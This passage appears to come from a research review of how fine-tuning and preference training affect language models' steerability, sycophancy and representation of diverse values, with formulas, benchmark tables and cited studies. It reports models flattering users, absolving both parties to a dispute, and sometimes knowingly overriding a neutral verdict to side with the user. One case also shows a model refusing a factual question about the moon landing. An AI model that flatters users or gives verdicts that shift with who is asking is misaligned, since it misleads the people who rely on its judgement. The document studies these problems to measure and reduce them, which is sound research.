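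The repair in the table supports this reading, because the extra training restored steerability without any instructions to adopt a side. Free-text answers for a requested side even became slightly stronger than before any training. The default mostly survived, with exceptions. In the run trained towards short-term orientation, for example, the model's choice of the trained side dropped to 35% of questions. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one might simply help with the other.

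Two other results give reason to doubt that recognition is the whole explanation. Before training, Llama followed both sides on 88% of questions but recognised both on only 76%, so it must sometimes have followed an instruction without passing the matching recognition test. The researchers also repeated the SFT experiment with Pew survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagreed. After one-sided training on those questions, steerability fell from 46% to 31%, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

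The repair, training on recognition, still worked on the political questions, though less completely. It raised steerability to 66%, well above its starting point, and left the default at 90%. So the evidence that the repair works seems stronger than the evidence for why it works. Dierking and colleagues also propose changing the default using a training objective called stance-distribution matching.

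The researchers stress that their setup "is not meant to characterize deployed LLMs", whose training combines many objectives and values. No developer is likely to train a chatbot on hundreds of questions that all favour collectivism. The researchers also ran each setting only once, so some differences between settings could be chance.

### Steerability in released models

Studies of released models find limited steerability, but most don't show what causes it. When Santurkar and colleagues asked models to answer OpinionQA's survey questions as a member of a particular group would, the mismatch with that group's opinions persisted. Durmus and colleagues' model failed differently. It followed the instruction but exaggerated how many Russians disapprove of sex between unmarried adults. The multiple-choice test in the one-sided experiments wouldn't detect such exaggeration, because it checks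 only whether the model picks the requested side.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) makes the more informative comparison, between released models and the pretrained models behind them. As Dierking and colleagues summarise it, the released models were less steerable across a broad set of tasks. This places the loss somewhere after pretraining in real products, but doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of preference training. The comparison also concerns a somewhat different skill. Some of the tasks show a model a few of one person's answers and ask it to predict the next, so the model has to infer the person's perspective, whereas the prompt in the one-sided experiments states it. A chatbot could be poor at inferring from a few remarks that someone thinks it's fine to leave dishes soaking, and still argue for that view well when told to.

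More training does not necessarily reduce this kind of flexibility steadily. Dierking and colleagues cite a study by Goyal, Baek and colleagues of prompts that contradict facts a model has memorised. During SFT, models at first relied more on information in the prompt, then less. If steerability towards opinions changes in the same way, testing only before and after SFT could miss the decline, because the early gain might offset the later loss. Developers would also have to test the model during training.

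## Does the verdict change with who tells the story?

If "one evaluator" means the current user, optimising for approval should make the model adopt that user's perspective, even when the user has only asked who is right. This should lead the model to tell each party to a quarrel that they are in the right.

### How rewarding approval could produce agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. It considers prompts that state or imply a false belief, such as "I believe climate change is a hoax". An answer counts as sycophantic if it endorses that belief.

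Suppose the reference model endorses the belief in a share p of its answers. Ideal RLHF multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β the KL weight, and then rescales. Let m₁ be the average of this multiplier over the endorsing answers and m₀ its average over the correcting ones. After training, the share of endorsing answers is

p·m₁ / [p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀]

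and subtracting p gives the change:

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / [p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀]

Everything here except m₁ − m₀ is positive, so sycophancy rises if m₁ exceeds m₀ and falls if m₀ exceeds m₁. Optimisation therefore increases agreement only if the reward favours it, and a reward that favours corrections makes the model less sycophantic.

The multiplier gives extra weight to the highest scores, so training can favour answers that score lower on average. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 90% of the endorsing answers score −1 and the other 10%, perhaps the most charming ones, score +1. Endorsing answers then score 0.8 points lower on average. If the reference model endorses the belief half the time, training at β = 1 lowers that share to 38%. Training at β = 0.1 raises it to over 99.9%, because the few high-scoring answers get most of the weight. The switch from lowering the share to raising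 it happens as β falls below about 0.46.

Shapira and colleagues note that a reference model that is confident of the truth is largely protected, because p(1 − p) is close to zero. But a small β can overcome this. If a model endorses a false belief in 0.1% of its answers and endorsement scores one point higher, that share rises to 0.3% at β = 1 and to 96% at β = 0.1.

When training changes the model only slightly, the average scores determine the direction of the change, and the researchers trace these scores back to the raters. Only comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correcting one matter. Each such pair has some odds that a rater prefers the endorsing answer. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, endorsing answers get the higher average score exactly when the average logarithm of these odds is positive. Endorsing answers can therefore win most pairs and still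 get the lower average score. For example, if they win nine pairs by 60 to 40 but lose the tenth by 99 to 1, the average logarithm is slightly negative.

This average measures a preference for whatever stance the prompt signals, so it can be positive for opposite stances on the same question, as when each flatmate rewards the answer that sides with them.

Raters might reward agreement because they find a supportive answer kinder, even if they don't share the user's belief, or because they share the belief and prefer to see it confirmed. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that ratings from prompt writers produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent people, but they don't test this.

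### What rewards favour in practice

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, they added a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer by asking whether it was sure.

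The researchers then drew several answers from an SFT model and kept the one with the highest score. When they drew more answers, the selected answer was sycophantic more often on prompts where the reward favoured endorsement, and less often on the other prompts. This supports the proposed mechanism. But the reward favoured the correction on most prompts, so whether optimisation makes a model more sycophantic overall depends on the mix of prompts and the size of the reward gaps. It apparently did in this experiment, since the RLHF version of the model was more sycophantic than the SFT version.

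Factual questions may understate the problem, because a rater can look up the right answer. With personal advice, there is often nothing to look up. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined preference data for 1,445 advice queries and found that 38% of the preferred answers validated the user's feelings, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Preferred answers were also more often indirect (58% compared with 54%), but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Telling someone that their frustration is understandable is not the same as taking their side, and these differences are small, though optimisation can enlarge them.

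The best-known case in a released product is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

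People who rate ChatGPT's answers have usually written the prompts too, so the case fits the conjecture about who does the rating. It also suggests that, within the same system, rewarding users' approval can encourage agreement while the older reward restrains it. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

### Disputes told from each side

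Cheng and colleagues also tested directly whether a model's verdict depends on who tells the story. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster is at fault. The researchers took 1,591 posts in which readers had judged the poster not at fault and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's perspective. They gave each version to a model separately and told it to answer only "YTA" (you're the asshole) or "NTA" (not the asshole). The score is the share of pairs in which the model answers "NTA" to both versions.

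In a second version of the test, the models answered freely, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer validated the teller's feelings or perspective. The table gives both results for the eleven models.

| Model | Absolves both tellers | Validates both tellers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 49% | 72% |
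| Llama 4 Scout | 56% | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 57% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 67% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 64% |
| Average | 48% | 60% |

The GPT-4o in the table is a release from November 2024, before the failed update. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the rates are no guide to current products, but they show how much models can differ. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 all had extensive post-training and absolved both tellers in less than a quarter of pairs, so such training doesn't have to produce a high rate. Size doesn't explain the differences, since the Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters scored almost the same.

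The second column is weaker evidence of inconsistency, because a mediator could tell both flatmates that their irritation makes sense without contradicting herself. Absolving both is harder to defend. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats it as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because favouring two opposed users requires inconsistent moral judgements.

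Even so, a low score doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts. The test counts only pairs in which the model absolves both tellers, so a model that blames both scores zero, even though its verdict also changes with the teller. And because the only options are "YTA" and "NTA", a model that judges the quarrel to be a misunderstanding, with nobody at fault, may answer "NTA" to both tellers without contradiction.

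### When two accounts justify two verdicts

A more basic objection is that the two versions may describe different events, which can justify different verdicts. Cheng and colleagues assume that people would endorse only one side of each conflict, but they don't compare their paired score with human answers to confirm this.

In a five-week student project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) checked the automatically rewritten posts and found that 52% had lost important details. When Wang kept only the faithful rewrites, the measured rate of sycophancy fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial. Lost details therefore explain part of the effect. Wang also found that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, absolved both tellers in 49% of pairs, compared with 66% for DeepSeek V3, which suggests that reasoning before answering may help. Even a faithful rewrite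 can change the emphasis, though, so the rate for faithful rewrites still isn't a pure measure of the pull towards the user.

In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues separated the account from the user by rewriting the prompts in the third person, so that the user appeared to be asking about someone else's conflict.

| Model | Absolves both, first person | Absolves both, third person | Validates both, first person | Validates both, third person |
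|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 35% | 69% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 64% | 64% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 68% | 57% | 4% |

The change removed much of the comforting language but hardly affected the verdicts. If the models had absolved both tellers mainly to please the user, they should have done so less often once neither teller was the user. The models may instead treat whichever account they read as true, or tend to answer "NTA" whatever the post contains. The rewriting may also not have fully worked, since some models still addressed the person in the story as "you" on other advice questions.

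Christian and Mazor avoid the problem of missing details by including both accounts in full in every prompt. They tested GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen 2.5 model and found that the verdicts still largely favoured the user. Their result is better evidence that being the user matters in itself, although it covers only 60 disputes and two models.

### Which training stage makes models agree

If preference training causes the problem, models should absolve both tellers more often after that stage. Yang and colleagues ran the paired Reddit test on the released stages of three open models. The preference stage used DPO for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and a related method for SmolLM3. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model absolved both tellers.

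| Stage | SmolLM3 (3B) | OLMo 3 (7B) | Tülu 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.1% | 98.6% | 76.3% |
| After SFT | 71.0% | 81.1% | 97.5% |
| After preference training | 47.0% | 87.6% | 99.4% |
| Final model | 60.5% | 87.5% | 99.7% |

We can learn almost nothing about moral judgement from the first row, because the pretrained models gave nearly the same label to every post. SmolLM3 almost always answered "YTA", so it almost never absolved both tellers, while OLMo 3 almost always answered "NTA" and so absolved nearly everyone. We can't conclude from these figures that SFT made SmolLM3 sycophantic or OLMo 3 less so.

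The same problem may affect Tülu 3 after training. On a separate set of 2,000 posts in which the forum had blamed the poster, the SFT version absolved 95% of the posters and the final version 99%. The model might favour whoever tells the story, or it might just favour the label "NTA", and the test can't distinguish the two. OLMo 3 absolved about 90% of the blamed posters, so the same doubt applies to it, though less strongly.

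SmolLM3's drop from 71% to 47% may partly reflect missing verdicts, because Yang and colleagues counted answers without a readable verdict as non-sycophantic. On the blamed posts, 11% of answers lacked one after SFT and 17% did in each of the two later versions. If verdicts were missing at the same rates in the paired test, independently for each teller, SmolLM3 absolved both tellers in about 89% of the fully answered pairs after SFT, 69% after preference training and 88% in the final model. With this rough correction, the rate still falls during preference training but barely changes from SFT to the final model. The developers made the final model by averaging the weights of the preference-trained model with those of another checkpoint, so the later rise didn't come from more feedback.

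Preference training raised the rate by 6.5 points in OLMo 3 and about 2 points in Tülu 3, and lowered it in SmolLM3. The rate was already high after SFT in all three models, which is evidence against preference training being the main source of their inconsistency. The increase in OLMo 3 suggests that preference training made a smaller contribution in that model.

Yang and colleagues found similar results on three broader benchmarks, which measure whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, agrees with a user's stated opinions, or protects the user's self-image. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest rise at any stage after SFT came from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which increased OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points. That stage rewards answers that pass a check, so a rise in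 agreement after SFT isn't necessarily caused by training for human approval.

But some effects of preference training are larger than the averages suggest. On posts where the forum had blamed the author, DPO made OLMo 3 validate the author 14 points more often, answer indirectly 18 points more often, and accept the author's framing 17 points less often. It made Tülu 3 answer indirectly 16 points more often. The broader self-image score leaves out indirectness on these posts, so it misses one of the clearest increases. However, SFT had already raised this indirectness by nearly 60 points in both models, which supports the view that SFT matters more.

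The researchers also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They gave each model questions that came with a user's opinion and recorded its internal activity on answers that agreed with the user and answers that disagreed. The average difference between the two gives a direction in the model's internal state, and they scored each dataset by how strongly its text activated that direction. SFT and preference data scored about the same per example in two of the three model families, but training used 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. In every family, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets.

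Counting examples probably understates the influence of preference data, because DPO trains on the difference between preferred and rejected answers. A small but consistent difference can therefore matter even if the preference data is no more sycophantic overall. Yang and colleagues found that preferred answers scored higher than rejected ones in all three families, as we would expect from the argument about raters.

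All three models are small, and larger commercial models may behave differently. Human approval may also have influenced the models earlier, through SFT data written by preference-trained models. This would be compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory, which describes how a reward changes the starting model and doesn't rule out that the model had already learned sycophancy elsewhere.

### Hiding the user's side from the model

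If a verdict depends on which party is the user, one remedy is to hide that information from the model. Christian and Mazor call this self-blinding. They give the model a tool for prompting a fresh copy of itself. The model removes the biasing information, sends the rest to the copy, and receives the copy's answer before giving its own.

Simply telling a model to ignore the information works poorly. Christian and Mazor's fullest evidence for this comes from a separate test with yes-or-no decisions on matters such as loans and promotions. They compared each model's answer with the one it gave when the prompt didn't mention the person's race or gender, and measured the gap in log-odds. A gap of 1 multiplies or divides the odds of "yes" by about 2.7.

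| Instruction | Qwen 2.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from what the model would have said without the information. The last, the most direct request for a blind decision, moved them furthest. Some of these shifts may not have changed the final answer, because when a model gives "yes" a very high probability, even a large change in the odds can leave "yes" as the answer. The instructions did reduce some systematic preferences for one group over another, so a developer who checked only group averages might have thought they worked.

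GPT-4.1 could query a copy of itself. It did so in 35% of cases when asked to answer as if it didn't know, but never when told not to discriminate. Its queries never mentioned race or gender explicitly, but 18% still contained gendered pronouns, as did 65% of Qwen's. The researchers therefore also gave the models answers from copies that had received correctly edited prompts.

In the user disputes, access to the blinded copy's verdict made the models much less sycophantic. In a minority of cases, a model was given that verdict and still overrode it in the user's favour. Christian and Mazor describe this as knowingly sycophantic behaviour. A more cautious reading is only that these cases can't be explained by an inability to work out the neutral verdict, since the model already had it.

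Blinding works well in these disputes because the prompt contains both accounts, but a real user usually supplies only one. Replacing "I" with "person A" wouldn't recover details the user had left out, and in the Reddit test the verdicts barely changed when the prompts were in the third person. For an ordinary chatbot, asking what the other flatmate would say might help more than hiding which flatmate is typing.

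### Changing the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction during training. The developer subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief, and sets the penalty at

max{0, β · ln(m₁ / m₀)}

The penalty reduces m₁ to m₀ whenever m₁ is larger, so optimisation no longer makes the model more sycophantic. The researchers prove that, among all models that meet this condition, the result is the closest to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced. But the penalty only prevents an increase. If SFT has already produced a model that absolves both tellers in most disputes, as in the three open models, most of the problem would remain. The penalty also requires a program that can recognise agreement, which is difficult when an answer endorses a belief through tone or selective emphasis.

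Preference training can also reduce sycophancy if the preferred responses are less sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B to stop validating users when human respondents had not. The share of disputes in which it validated both tellers fell from 64% to 6%. They also trained models to favour particular values, and the model trained to favour responsibility absolved both tellers in 23% of pairs. These results suggest that the preferences matter more than the training method, as the formula implies.

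But even with good preferences, ordinary RLHF never rewards consistency as such. The reward model scores one answer to one prompt. If x₁ is the washer's prompt and x₂ the soaker's, the reward from the two conversations is

r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂)

and neither term depends on both answers. If "you're in the right" earns the top score in each conversation, the contradiction costs nothing. If the raters have no preference between the two flatmates, a model that always backs the washer earns no more than one that backs whoever is typing. Nobody comparing answers within a single conversation could mark the contradiction down, however careful they were, because the other conversation is not in front of them.

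Separate scoring doesn't require consistent verdicts, but it can produce them as a by-product if the reward model has learned to penalise siding with whoever asks. The model trained to favour responsibility may have become more consistent in this way.

A developer could require it by scoring answers in pairs and subtracting a penalty when the two verdicts conflict:

r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂) − λ · c(y₁, y₂)

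Here c is 1 if the answers contradict each other and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Training with this penalty would need many matched disputes, and Wang's audit suggests that machine-written ones would often be poor matches. If the two accounts gave different facts, the penalty would train the model to ignore a difference that should affect the verdict. Pairs that contain both accounts in full, as in Christian and Mazor's disputes, would avoid this problem. The penalty still wouldn't make the verdict fair, because a model could avoid every contradiction by always siding with the person who washes up straight after dinner.

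## Feedback from more groups of people

Raters who wash their dishes right after dinner would find nothing wrong with a model that always sides with people who do the same. The obvious remedy seems to be recruiting some raters who leave their dishes to soak. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that more varied feedback improves accuracy as well as fairness, because people in different social positions notice different mistakes. They cite primatology, where explanations of social hierarchies focused on males until more women entered the field. In the college-advice example, a student from a low-income family would probably be the first to notice that the chatbot no longer mentions the Pell Grant.

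Their argument is philosophical. Empirically, whether more varied raters change a model's answers depends a lot on which answers the raters get to compare.

### Who chooses the model

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) gives some idea of how much the choice of raters could matter. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked them to spend two-thirds of their conversations on their values or on something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale.

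The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and one Llama model ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of this is probably noise, since rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a lot, and people chose their own topics.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. In the US sample, all-male groups tended to choose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by representative groups. All-white groups tended to choose models that the whole population rated more highly but that non-white participants rated lower. A developer who looked only at the average rating would have counted that as an improvement. No model satisfied everyone, and even the most popular one was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when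 it appeared alongside other models.

So which existing model wins depends partly on who is choosing. But the researchers didn't train a model on the ratings, and training might not reproduce the disagreement in them.

### Two raters and two near-copies

Suppose a developer recruits one rater who thinks leaving dishes to soak overnight is fine and another who thinks it's inconsiderate. The SFT model nearly always condemns soaking, so the raters compare "Leaving dishes overnight is inconsiderate" with "It's a bit inconsiderate to leave dishes overnight". Both pick the gentler answer, so the developer records their shared preference for gentleness but not their disagreement about soaking. Training on that preference will produce a model that still condemns soaking, but more politely.

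The Bradley–Terry formula shows why the opinion is lost. Write a rater's score for an answer as

r(y) = w · s(y) + q(y)

where s(y) is 1 if the answer accepts soaking and 0 if it condemns it, w is how much the rater values acceptance, and q(y) covers everything else, such as tone. The probability that the rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

σ(w · [s(y₁) − s(y₂)] + q(y₁) − q(y₂))

If both answers condemn soaking, the square bracket is zero and w drops out. Any value of w, positive or negative, then fits the choice equally well, so no method can recover it from that comparison. Adding raters or recording who chose what doesn't help. DPO uses the same formula, and SFT on the preferred answers can only train a model to imitate answers that somebody was shown. At best, a reward model could estimate a rater's view of soaking from choices on other subjects.

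Developers usually draw the candidate answers independently. If the model accepts soaking in a share p of its answers, the chance that a set of four contains both positions is 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴, which is 88% when p is 50%, 19% when p is 5%, and 4% when p is 1%. SFT makes a model's answers more alike before any rater sees them, so it can limit what the model learns from preference training. This also helps explain why Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets usually take the same stance.

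### How alike the candidates are

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between what people want and what models offer them. The study, done mostly at Meta, also produced a preference dataset called Community Alignment.

The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked one of four answers. One was an ordinary answer from a Llama model. The researchers prepared the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. Most prompts concerned the World Values Survey's axes of traditional versus secular values and "survival" (economic and physical security) versus self-expression. A secular choice scored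 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0, and the second axis used the same scoring method.

In every country, people's average scores centred near the middle but varied widely, with a substantial share of people in each of the four combinations of values. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o classify the answers. On the answers prepared for the survey, GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' labels 80–91% of the time, depending on the language and axis. In English, all 21 models fell almost entirely in the secular and self-expressive quadrant. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

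Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers match only 41% of human preferences. They took the lowest score that any model reached on each axis and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. This cut-off is fairly crude, because people just below it count as unrepresented while people far more secular than any model count as represented. The main analysis also leaves out cases where a participant picked the ordinary Llama answer, so the other 59% weren't necessarily unhappy with what models already write. Still, the contrast between varied people and uniform models doesn't depend on the exact cut-off.

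The sets of answers that raters would compare are also uniform. When the researchers drew sets of four answers from each model, only 15% of the sets, on average across models, included a traditional answer, and 30% included one expressing survival values. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each next word, to its usual value of 1. Lower temperatures showed no consistent pattern, so there is little reason to expect that more random wording would produce more varied values.

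### Asking for answers that differ

Their solution is *negatively correlated sampling*, in which one kind of response becomes less likely once the set already contains one of that kind. They prompted one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single reply. The model can then make each response differ from those it has already written, which it can't do when the developer samples them separately. The prompt didn't name any values, but the share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival response to 53%.

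To test whether this affects training, Zhang and colleagues made three datasets from PRISM's opening prompts. The first had candidate answers drawn independently from a single Llama model, the second kept PRISM's original candidates from 21 models, and the third had negatively correlated candidates from the same Llama model. GPT-4o then chose the preferred answers according to one value at a time, such as tradition. The researchers used each dataset to steer two Llama models by SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning, or ten examples in the prompt. GPT-4o then judged whether the steered model expressed the value more strongly than the original.

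With independently drawn candidates, the further-trained models won little more than half of these comparisons, which is close to chance. Drawing the candidates from 21 models instead of one didn't solve the problem. With negatively correlated candidates, the win rate rose to around 70–90%, so prompting one model for variety produced much better training data than sampling 21 models in the ordinary way. The Llama models could evidently express traditional values all along, since one of them had written the varied candidates.

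The same GPT-4o judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so its mistakes could have inflated the win rates. But it did both jobs for all three datasets, so the comparison between them is fairly convincing. The larger limitation is that the "rater" was a language model with a single, fixed value. The experiment shows that varied candidates make a preference learnable, but it didn't test what happens when people with opposing preferences rate those candidates together.

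Pooling the raters' choices could leave a minority worse off. If raters only see answers that condemn soaking, the majority's view of it has no direct influence on the model. Once they see answers on both sides, a 60–40 split in their preferences affects the reward, and optimisation can enlarge that split. How the developer combines the ratings therefore matters more when the candidate answers vary.

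The Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons, about two-thirds of them in languages other than English, by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For the opening prompts, annotators compared three negatively correlated answers and one ordinary Llama answer. At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions divide, whereas PRISM had only one annotator per prompt.

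### Separate models for separate groups

A more direct test is to train a separate model on each group's ratings and compare the results. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, did this with 1,095 participants from the US and Germany. Each rated five answers to gender-related prompts on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. The answers all came from a model without safety filtering, so some were quite objectionable.

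The groups judged the same pool of answers differently. Men rated them less toxic than women did. Conservatives and Black participants rated them more emotionally aware than liberals and white participants did. The researchers then used DPO to train separate versions of seven models, using the same number of ratings from each group in a comparison. GPT-4o-mini scored the outputs.

| Feedback compared | Quality scored | Difference between the trained models |
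|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher with liberal feedback |
| White and Black | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher with white feedback |
| Female and male | Toxicity | 0.035 lower with female feedback |

The paper puts these differences at roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. They are statistically significant, and each was limited to the quality the raters judged. Women's feedback on toxicity, for instance, had no significant effect on emotional awareness. So the raters' identity can change a model's outputs even when the prompts, the candidate answers and the training method stay the same.

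We can't conclude from these scores that liberals or white people give better feedback. In each comparison, the group that rated the original answers more harshly produced the higher-scoring model, perhaps because its ratings gave training more to correct. The scores for emotional awareness also came from a single language model. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but if its ratings are closer to those liberals would give, they will favour the model trained on liberals' feedback. A fairer test would be to have both liberals and conservatives compare the two models.

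People within each group also disagreed with each other. On toxicity, agreement within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A model trained on women's ratings therefore learns from many women who disagree with each other.

How the developer handled disagreement between raters mattered more than which group supplied the ratings. Compared with no training, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, while taking a majority vote on each answer reduced it by 0.158. Ali and colleagues conclude that including dissent improves safety instead of competing with it. Keeping every rating also produces about three times as many training labels, which could account for part of the difference. But replacing the ratings with their average, which leaves one label per answer, reduced toxicity by nearly as much (0.229). Using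 only the answers on which all raters agreed reduced toxicity by 0.039, though this also discarded about 85% of the answers.

They did find a trade-off between low toxicity and emotional awareness. Training for both reduced toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.243 when low toxicity was the only goal. Training for both also made the models more emotionally aware, but not significantly more than training for either goal alone. If two groups care about different qualities, one model trained for both may serve one of the groups less well than a model trained for that group alone.

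Liu and colleagues found much larger effects in their experiment with Democrats' and Republicans' survey answers, but they trained on one-word differences of opinion. Ali and colleagues' smaller shifts are probably a better guide to ordinary rating work, at least for prompts about gender.

### When the public writes the rules

A developer can also ask people for rules instead of ratings. Constitutional AI trains models on written principles, which the developer normally chooses. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had the public write the principles.

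They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals, casting 38,252 votes. After the researchers had removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that training couldn't implement, 275 statements remained. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns and scored each statement s by

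GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

GAC stands for *group-aware consensus*. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's existing principles, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would score 0.72 and just miss the cut-off.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this objection, because the smaller group could block a rule that the larger one wanted. Since neither probability can exceed 1, a statement could pass only if at least 72% of each group agreed. But the smaller group couldn't get its own rule adopted without the larger group's support, and a minority too small to form a separate group had no such protection. The method therefore favours statements that nearly everyone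 accepts over a range of views.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, including the human feedback on helpfulness. The two sets of principles shared about half of their concepts. The public's principles put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities.

| Measure | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
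|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| Match with Americans' opinions (OpinionQA) | 2–3 points lower for every political group | 2–3 points higher for every political group |

Elo scores convert wins in head-to-head comparisons into points, and a two-point difference is well within the margin of error. People also compared how the models handled attempts to elicit harmful answers. Those scores differed by 22 points, equivalent to one model winning 53% of comparisons, but it isn't clear which model did better because the paper labels the score as harmfulness in one place and harmlessness in another.

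The last row of the table is the most relevant. Principles from a representative sample of Americans made the model match every American political group slightly less well, and its relative closeness to liberals and conservatives didn't measurably change. The researchers think the model declined to give opinions more often because the public had asked for impartiality. It was still direct about facts. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the model with Anthropic's principles refused to answer. People's own opinions are evidently a poor guide to the opinions they want a chatbot to express. If so, a low match with survey answers doesn't always mean that a model has ignored the public.

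The comparison can't show how faithfully either model follows its principles, since the researchers had no direct measure of this. *C3AI* (2025) lists this question as not yet investigated.

OpenAI later tried something similar with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each prompt they were given on sensitive subjects. Three of the four answers represented different opinions about how best to respond, so participants could express preferences that they couldn't have shown by ranking nearly identical answers. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

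OpenAI used the results to revise the Model Spec, adopting some proposals and deferring or rejecting others. It focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. OpenAI reported changes to the text but no comparison of a model's answers before and after, so we can't tell whether the exercise changed what users see.

### Taking part through an agent

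Some research on public input measures only whether people like the process. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents that interview a person and then argue for that person's views in a group discussion. In their trial, 746 Americans helped divide a budget between AI safety priorities by joining a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, or giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part themselves, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Participants rated the agent discussion as about as fair as joining it directly.

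This may be useful for making policy, but no developer retrained a model on the resulting budgets. The other members of each discussion were simulated, so the trial didn't test whether real opponents would accept the same outcome. In nearly 6,000 discussions between agents alone, Anthis and colleagues found that a simulated person got more of what they wanted if they told their agent to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. So a process can seem fair to the people in it and still give more weight to those whose agents write longer messages.

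### Rare perspectives and targeted questions

A developer who wants to represent a small group usually can't collect thousands of ratings from it, so it matters which questions the group answers. Experiments from June 2026 steered a model towards particular groups' values by placing examples of their judgements in its prompt. The examples often didn't need to come from people, because the model could infer a group's judgements by searching for a set in which each judgement helped to predict the others. Across four benchmarks, the inferred judgements worked as well as correct labels.

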